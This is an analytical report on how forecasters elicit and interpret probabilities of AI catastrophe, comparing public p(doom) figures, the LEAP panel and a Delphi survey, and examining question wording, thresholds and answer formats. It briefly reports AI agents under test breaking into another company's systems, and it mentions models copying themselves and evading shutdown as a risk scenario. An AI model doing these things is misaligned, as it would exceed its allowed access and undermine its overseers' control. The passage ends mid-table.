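# How forecasters ask for and correct probabilities of AI catastrophe

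## What a probability of AI catastrophe means and why it is hard to obtain

A probability of AI catastrophe expresses how strongly someone expects artificial intelligence to cause a disaster of a given size by a given date. Researchers obtain these probabilities by elicitation, a set procedure for getting a person, or recently an AI model, to state a belief as a probability. They have questioned AI scientists, the general public and superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which mostly covered short-range questions. Company heads and well-known scientists also give their own numbers in interviews and posts, often calling them p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

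The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the surveys, defines an AI catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* as AI causing, within a five-year period, the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. This report uses that definition unless a study has its own. Most of the figures that circulated in 2026 came with no such definition.

### The figures in public use

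At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. He gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He did not specify an event or a date. His numbers also leave no room for a middling outcome, which makes them look more like a rough expression of hope and fear than a forecast.

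Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, was more definite. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate specifies an event and a deadline but gives only a lower bound, so it is consistent with both 11% and 60%. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", as MyJoyOnline reported; he was worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

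A day later the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he saw a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" in the next ten years. He accepted the figure in her question, saying that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he added that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

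Hinton's own usual range is 10% to 20%, but he has given it for different outcomes. In 2024 it was the chance of human extinction within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. In 2025 it was the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans, as TechSpot reported. In September 2026 it was the chance of "catastrophic harm", in an interview covered by NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. An AI system could take control without killing everyone, and a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. The same range can apply to all of these outcomes only if Hinton thinks they nearly always occur together.

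Panels that answer a written question give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert on its standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the lowest figure, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world.

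Studies define "catastrophic" very differently. In a survey described by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. The threshold for a catastrophic outcome was one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher.

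The event being forecast can also change when a source restates it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the same survey as finding a one-in-five chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm", and a new capability could satisfy that description even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute itself restated Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction "within the next few decades". Axios had defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which partly supports the reference to extinction, but the article gives no time frame.

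The probability forecasters give can depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gave results from a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. They put the probability of a tenth of humanity dying within a short period by the same date at 9%, nine times as high. Domain experts gave 6% and 20%.

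Differing definitions do not explain the whole spread, however. If everybody dies by 2036, then LEAP's event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2050, has also happened. Anyone who shares Hubinger's view must therefore give that event a probability of more than 10%, while the median expert gives it 2%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% in a decade would grow to about 22% by the end of 2050, so Hubinger and the panel disagree by more than the figures "10%" and "2%" suggest. It is impossible to tell whether Amodei disagrees with the panel.

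### Degrees of belief, odds and log odds

A probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, meaning a particular person's degree of belief given the evidence that person has. It can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates the share of houses that flood each year, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A person whose probability for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 10% considers it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from a drum of 100 balls, ten of them red. If the person thinks the catastrophe is more likely than that, the questioner increases the number of red balls among the 100 until the two seem equally likely. Bets can also measure a person's probability for ordinary events, but they don't work for extinction because nobody who bet on it could collect.

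Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Huang objected to Hinton's figure by saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He is right that Hinton didn't measure anything, and Hinton calls his own range a gut feeling. But Huang's 0% is also a degree of belief with no measurement behind it. Such beliefs can still be criticized if they break the rules of probability, for example by giving extinction 10% and a wider category of catastrophe that includes it 5%, or if they don't change in response to new evidence.

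Percentages are awkward for that last purpose, so forecasters often convert them to log odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 minus p, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising e to the power of the log odds gives the odds again, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. For example, log odds of −2.20 give odds of 0.111, and 0.111 divided by 1.111 is 10%.

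| Probability | Odds | Log odds | Where the figure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 to 332 | −5.81 | LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2030 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2050 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | The estimate Hinton called "not unreasonable" |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 | Amodei, "really, really badly" |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | A fair coin |

Evidence multiplies odds, so it adds to log odds. An observation that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not adds 1.61 to anyone's log odds, wherever they started. It should move a person at 2% to about 9%, a shift of 7 percentage points, and a person at 50% to about 83%, a shift of 33 points.

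Large differences of opinion can look small in percentage points when the probabilities are near zero. In a later project that Karger describes, a group sceptical of AI risk put the risk at 0.1% by 2100. They said they would raise it to 1% if an independent body concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. That is a rise of only 0.9 percentage points, but in log odds it is a move of 2.31, slightly more than the move from 10% to 50%.

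A probability of exactly zero has no log odds. Zero odds multiplied by any number remain zero, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who literally held Huang's view. He presumably meant "too small to bother with", but that could describe one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Suppose a forecaster answers "10%" to 200 different questions. If about 20 of the events occur, she is well calibrated at that level. If 50 occur, her "10%" has in practice meant 25%, and anyone who knows her record can correct for it. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster may also know very little. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but her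 forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, so that forecasters can compare their results. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 or 0.96. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects an average score of 0.090 from saying 10% and 0.096 from saying 2%, so they expect to do slightly better by stating their true belief. Rules that favor honest forecasts in this way are called proper. At very low probabilities, the Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts. If the event does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ in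 score by only about 0.0001. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever occurred, separates those two forecasts better, and it gives a forecast of 0% an infinitely bad score if the event happens.

### No base rate, no verdict, little practice

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened in the past. AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, but that fact alone doesn't determine how likely it is to happen. A rule of thumb from Laplace puts the chance of an event in the next trial, after n trials without one, at 1 divided by n + 2. As an illustration, take each year as a trial. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives about 17% for the coming year. Counting from 1956, when the field of artificial intelligence got its name, gives 1.4%, and counting from the origin of our species,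 about 300,000 years ago, gives 0.0003%. None of these periods includes such a catastrophe, so the differences come entirely from the choice of starting point. That choice depends on which stretch of history resembles the years ahead, and Hinton and Huang disagree about this.

Data on smaller disasters can partly substitute for data on catastrophes. In the Financial Times in September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford pointed to the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which AI models forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. He noted that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. How much they can learn depends on how steeply the frequency of AI disasters falls as their size grows, and nobody yet has the data to estimate this.

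The second trouble is that no verdict comes in time to be useful. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, made forecasting accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and then, in Harford's phrase, to "set a deadline and wait". For the death of all humans, Harford observes, this is "not wholly satisfactory". If the forecast comes true, nobody is left to score it. (A catastrophe at LEAP's threshold would leave survivors, who would have other concerns.)

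If the predicted catastrophe does not happen, we learn very little about whether the forecast probability was right. Someone in 2026 might think the probability of extinction within a decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of survival until 2036 is 90% on the first view and 99% on the second, so surviving the decade would shift this person's odds only from 50–50 to about 52–48 in favor of the 1% figure.

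One remedy is to find nearer events on which the two sides disagree. Karger's team tried this with 22 people, in one group that put AI risk by 2100 at about 25% and another that put it at 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best question they found was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by about one percentage point. Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger was disappointed by the result.

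People also get almost no practice with probabilities under 1%, which is where many answers about AI catastrophe lie. If a forecaster answers 100 independent questions about events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. With a 0.1% chance each, that rises to 90%, so seeing none would be unsurprising in either case. She would need roughly a thousand resolved questions to tell the two probabilities apart clearly, since she could then expect about ten events at 1% and one at 0.1%. Karger says of his own field that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

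### Where errors enter

A probability like the one Hinton gave the BBC can be wrong because of the question, the respondent, or what the respondent has recently seen. The question Hinton was asked supplied a number for him to accept or reject. It also asked for the chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which a listener may take to mean the chance that AI will do so or the chance that it will become able to. Faults in a question affect everyone who answers it, so asking more people does not reduce the error.

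Respondents add errors of their own, partly because understanding neural networks is a different skill from estimating the probability of rare events. The most outspoken people may also have reasons to favor one answer. Huang sells AI chips, and Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations. Harford lists wanting attention and reputation among the ordinary motives for making predictions, and he doubts that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to start a discussion of regulation. Averaging can cancel some of the respondents' biases if those biases differ from person to person.

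Recent experience is harder to deal with because it can shift everyone's forecasts at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by September Hinton was citing agents' ability to break into other accounts as "a stark warning". Availability bias is the error of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, or unlikely because none do. It can raise a forecast in the weeks after a widely reported break-in, and lower one for a pathway to disaster that has never made the news.

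Such an incident may be real evidence about what AI systems can do and how well their makers control them, so a forecast that rises after one is not necessarily biased. The bias is the part of the rise that the evidence does not justify, and measuring it requires an independent estimate of how much the forecast should have risen.

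## Writing the question and choosing the answer scale

A forecast must concern a definite event before anyone can work out how far an incident should move it. For AI catastrophe, the question needs a threshold of harm, a deadline, a rule for deciding what AI caused and, often, a condition such as "if AI progress is rapid". A good recent example is the ninth survey wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy every month and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

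### What a question has to fix

The threshold made a very large difference in Wave 9. The median expert gave a 2% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The same experts answered both questions in the same three weeks, so either figure could fairly be reported as their probability of an AI disaster.

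The smaller event has two alternative thresholds, 50 deaths or $100 billion in costs, a ratio of $2 billion per death. A software failure that paralysed banks and ports could qualify on cost alone without hurting anyone. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, both of which could be very expensive and kill few people.

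LEAP's question about catastrophe sets a deadline and also requires the deaths to fall within a five-year period. If AI killed 1.5% of humanity every year for ten years, the toll would reach about 15%, but no five-year period would pass the question's 10% threshold. Someone who fears a slow decline like this could honestly give a low probability and still be very worried.

Readers can also mistake the effect of a later deadline for growing alarm. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These figures rise mainly because the later deadlines cover more time. The probability added by each deadline, divided by the number of years it adds, is between 0.06% and 0.09% a year.

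Deciding what AI caused is harder. About 60 million people die every year anyway, roughly 4% of humanity over five years, so a forecaster can't just count deaths. The institute asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and separately about a catastrophe from any source. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if progress is slow. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Experts who gave it a smaller share considered the other routes serious dangers in their own right. The two groups may also disagree partly about what counts as caused by AI. Someone who counts any war or pandemic in which AI played a part will give AI a larger share than someone who counts only disasters that would not have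 happened without it, even if they expect the same future.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, quote an expert in their survey who had this difficulty. Doctors estimate kidney function with a statistical formula that overestimates it in some groups of patients. Those patients are then less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths as harm or only the deaths beyond those expected under the most likely alternative. That alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover, in which case the formula might have caused few or no extra deaths.

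A stranger should also be able to decide afterwards whether the event happened. In Wave 9 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had read the criterion could have predicted this ruling, and the institute can only score forecasters fairly if it applies the criterion as written.

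### Forecasts with a condition attached

For many of the Wave 9 questions, the institute described a possible future and asked for a probability given that future. In its slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's probabilities of an AI catastrophe were:

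| Deadline | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional forecasts can be checked for consistency, because a person's overall probability must be an average of her conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each future is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and one person had given all the answers in the table, the row for 2030 would imply that she put the chance of rapid progress at 24%, the row for 2050 at 25% and the row for 2100 at 38%. The last figure doesn't match the other two, but this doesn't prove that any expert was inconsistent. Progress could fall between the two scenarios, and the median answers in different cells may come from different people.

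The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high in the rapid future as in the slow one. That fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The forecasts alone don't show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk. A forecaster who learned that progress had been rapid would also infer something about the rest of the world, and the danger may come from there.

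Suppose, for illustration, that an all-out AI race between the great powers is 50% likely, and that rapid progress is 90% likely with a race and 10% likely without one. Suppose also that racing governments skip safety tests, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 2050 from 0.5% to 5.5%, however fast AI advances. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid will think it 90% likely that there was a race, so her probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 5%. If she learns that progress was slow, it is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. These are the panel's two answers for 2050, yet she believes that slowing AI down while the race continued would not reduce the risk.

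The conditional gap can also be too small. Rapid progress might be more likely in worlds where AI is easy to control, since companies would have fewer reasons to pause. Worlds with rapid progress would then be safer than average in that respect, which would hide some of the harm done by speed.

LEAP's forecasters seem to think that speed matters in itself. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. To find out how much of the fivefold gap they would attribute to lost time, a surveyor could ask them to imagine that something unrelated to AI policy slows progress, such as an earthquake that destroys the most advanced chip factories. Forecasters could infer very little from such a slowdown about whether governments were racing or whether AI was easy to control.

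Forecasts of good outcomes need the same care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, in which forecasters associated rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and life expectancy ten years higher. The institute presents these results as hints of how rapid progress could improve the world. Some of the improvement may instead come from whatever made the progress possible, such as a long period of peace and heavy spending on science.

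### Percentages or odds

Even when the event is fixed, the way people write down their answer can change it enormously. Alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates as a sample of the public. When it asked them for a percentage, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first showed people ten events with known odds, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn growing up to become US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction, and the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

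The answer for extinction from any cause had fallen by a factor of 750,000. In log odds, it moved from −2.9 to −16.5, more than twice the distance between LEAP's 0.3% and an even chance. The answer for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The institute had changed two things at once, the answer format and the list of examples, and either could be responsible. People who answer in percentages mostly write whole numbers, so someone who means "very unlikely, but possible" may put 1% or 5%, while in a 1-in-X format it is easy to add zeros. The list of examples went down to 1 in 10 million, and the typical answer was slightly lower than that. Respondents may have reasoned that extinction was a bit less likely than a given baby becoming president and taken their number from there. If the list had stopped at 1 in 1,000, they might have answered 1 in 5,000.

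Separating the two explanations would take four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. If people who saw the lightning example as "0.0003%" also gave tiny percentages, the examples would be the main cause. If people asked for odds still gave odds in the millions without seeing examples, the format would be the main cause.

Neither answer should be treated as what the public really believes. Most people have probably never considered whether extinction is closer to 1 in 20 or to 1 in 15 million, and they base their answer on what the survey shows them. Experts and superforecasters may be harder to move, since many of them already had views on the subject and they work with small probabilities more often. But the follow-up covered only the public, and the effect was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. A shift by a factor of ten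 would turn the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050 into 0.2%. One simple safeguard is to show respondents their answer in the other format before they confirm it, so that anyone who types 2% also sees "1 in 50".

### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

In an early LEAP survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

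In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why a forecast of how a panel will vote differs from the probability of the event itself. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. On average, she should expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Her best answer is this average because the institute scores answers by squared error. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely future, even though she would still believe that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

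Few respondents probably did this calculation. The question and its three scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and the institute did not repeat at the end what it was asking. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had misread it. The published 23% therefore probably mixes forecasts of a vote with plain probabilities of rapid progress, and nobody can now separate them. After the criticism, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new sentence describes the question accurately but doesn't change the answers of people who misunderstood it.

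The institute asked about a future vote of the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and it can't score a forecast without an agreed outcome. The institute's Ezra Karger gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for accuracy.

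Titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random. Titotal would ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, then add a question about the panel's vote for scoring. This seems clearly better, since it takes only one more line and most readers want the direct answer. Karger also pointed out that the error concerned a single question and had no large effect on the report's main findings. That is fair, although titotal considered that question the most important of the report's 18.

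In the comments on titotal's post, a reader named Yarrow Bouchard raised a different objection, that even the slow scenario might assume too much progress. In that scenario, household robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, but forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to pick one of the three scenarios, and some may have taken the list as a hint about which futures were reasonable. The same worry applies to conditional forecasts. A probability "if progress is slow" is only as clear as the description of slow progress, and people who think that description is too ambitious must start from a world they don't expect.

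### One hundred points for five levels of harm

A list of options may influence people's answers more when they must divide a fixed number of points among its items. Saeri and colleagues used this format in the survey that produced the much-quoted figure of 18 AI risks out of 24. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

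The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. In the later rounds, the team pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged.

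For every risk, the team asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, in the wording that MIT FutureTech published with the results. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, with definitions for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten give an idea of the scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
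| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached. The team originally started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after trial participants objected that some AI risks already do more than $10 billion of damage in a year. The team left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level. The different harms listed at the same level are also hard to treat as equal. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent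 authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

Eighteen of the 24 risks reached 10% in the business-as-usual scenario, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. The experts also gave estimates for a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organizations. In that scenario, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

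Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that these figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that they use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. Yet in the public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they compare that 10% with the limits in established risk management frameworks and conclude that it would be "intolerable" under most of them. That comparison only works if 10% is roughly right as a probability, which they do not claim in the footnote.

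### The pull of equal shares

Many of the 10% figures may be too high. Someone who has to divide 100 points among five boxes may start with 20 in each, and people tend to adjust too little from their starting point. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the survey divides up the possibilities.

A simple model treats the answer as a blend of an equal share and the person's own belief. Let p be the probability that the expert would give without any pull, and let λ be the weight of the equal share, from 0 for no pull to 1 for a person who puts 20 points in every box. With five boxes:

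answer = λ/5 + (1 − λ)p

Solving the formula for p gives p = (answer − λ/5) / (1 − λ). If the answer is 10% and λ is 0.3, p is (10% − 6%) / 0.7, or 5.7%. The table applies this formula to an answer of 10% and to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The values of λ are illustrative, because Saeri and colleagues did not measure λ.

| λ | p if the answer is 10% | p if the answer is 21.5% |
|---|---|---|
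| 0 | 10% | 21.5% |
| 0.3 | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 23.0% |

An answer of 10% could thus reflect a belief of 10%, a belief of 3% or no belief in catastrophe. Correcting for the pull towards 20% raises the panel's highest figure, 21.5%, only slightly, because the pull lowers any answer above 20%. Partition dependence is therefore a serious problem for the claim that 18 risks reach 10%, but it can't explain why the highest figure is so high.

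The study's own results limit λ. Since p can't be negative, no average answer can be lower than λ/5. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics (AI developers and states racing each other) at 7% under pragmatic mitigations, so λ was at most 0.35 for this question. If λ was the same throughout the survey, this limit rules out the two bottom rows of the table, and an answer of 10% means a belief of at least 4.6%. But λ may well differ from risk to risk, since people probably lean more on equal shares when they find a risk hard to think about.

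Measuring λ would be fairly easy. The team could give a random half of the experts seven boxes instead of five, with catastrophic harm divided by death toll into three levels. An equal split would then put three-sevenths of the points, about 43%, on catastrophe. Experts with a λ of 0.3 and a p of 5.7% would answer about 17% with seven boxes and 10% with five, and the team could calculate λ from the difference. (The extra boxes should differ only in size. Naming new ways for a catastrophe to happen tends to raise its judged probability for a separate reason, known as unpacking.)

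LEAP's question about catastrophe has only two outcomes, so an equal share would be 50%. Giving that equal share a weight (λ) of 0.01 would add half a percentage point, which is more than the median expert's entire answer of 0.3% by 2030. The typical LEAP expert's answer can therefore hardly have moved toward 50% at all. Perhaps people start from equal shares when they fill in boxes but not when they type a single probability.

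### Why the Delphi panel's numbers are higher

The Delphi panel's catastrophe has a higher threshold for deaths than LEAP's smaller disaster, a million compared with 50, and both count $100 billion in losses. On these criteria, LEAP's probability should be higher than the Delphi panel's, but it isn't. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that the event happens by 2050 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 if it happens at all, which together imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. (Multiplying two medians is only approximate. If experts took "at all" to include the years after 2050, the figure could be somewhat higher, though never above 25%.) The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, for a period that ends slightly earlier.

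The gap looks far wider when all the risks are combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask for the joint probability and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. The risk definitions also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the 21.5% and the 21.0% partly describe the same events. If all the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than 21.5%. The 85% is best ignored, but the 21.5% for a single risk still needs an explanation.

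The Delphi and LEAP estimates differ partly because they cover different futures. The Delphi figure of 21.5% assumes that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, while LEAP's 62% covers every future, including those in which governments act. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi figure is 12%, below LEAP's 15%. Someone who thought the two Delphi scenarios equally likely would estimate about 17%.

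The type of average also affects the reported probability. Saeri and colleagues report means, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If six of ten experts say 5%, two say 20% and two say 70%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, so a few very worried people could have pulled the mean well above the typical answer. The team has published its data, and anyone can work out the medians from it.

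The Delphi definition also includes harms that LEAP's leaves out. A total surveillance state or the worldwide loss of any shared sense of truth would count as catastrophic even if nobody died or lost money. Axios mentioned "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" in its report on the survey, but few readers of a headline about catastrophe will have thought of privacy. Intangible harm may account for most of the probability of a risk such as the centralization of power (18%).

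Even for financial losses, the two surveys may not have measured the same thing. LEAP's forecasters considered a single event that does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts judged how much harm a risk would do over five years, and many small losses can add up to $100 billion without any disaster. One Delphi respondent wrote that losses from AI discrimination would be very hard to keep under $20 billion a year, which makes $100 billion in five years. Cybercrime is an even clearer example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. An expert who attributed most of those losses to AI could put many points on "catastrophic" while expecting only a large increase in fraud.

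The panels differ too. The Delphi team let people nominate themselves and had them rate the risks they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues accept that both choices may have over-represented more worried people. They argue that the results are still "broadly consistent" with those from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. By that standard, an estimate of 21.5% would be consistent with any platform figure from about 2% upwards, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

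The broad definition of harm and the running total of losses seem the most important of these explanations, because they change what the experts were forecasting. The use of means could matter just as much if the answers are skewed enough. A researcher could test this by putting both questions to a single panel, with half of the members answering LEAP's version first. The researcher could also ask everyone who put points on "catastrophic" which kind of harm they had in mind.

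## Choosing whom to ask: experts, skilled forecasters, the public or AI models

Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40% to 60% band for the audience of a public event at Harvard University, who answered a slightly altered version before the event began. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 AI models the original question, and their median answer was 10%.

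No group has a track record on AI catastrophe that would settle whom to believe. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no estimate of this risk comes from a validated method, and that policymakers should not treat these estimates like ordinary forecasts. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, nevertheless advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. He objects specifically to forecasts of existential risk. Readers can judge a group's forecasts of that risk only indirectly, by how well its members forecast other things and how they came to take part.

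### AI researchers

AI researchers understand the technology and have watched it develop. But Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's future. For example, someone who trains neural networks has no special knowledge of whether governments could contain an engineered virus.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has surveyed them four times since 2016. The 2023 survey went to people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as almost all identical to those of earlier years, which makes it possible to compare the answers over time. To see how much wording mattered, the team randomly gave people different versions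 of many questions, including the one on extinction:

| Cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% |
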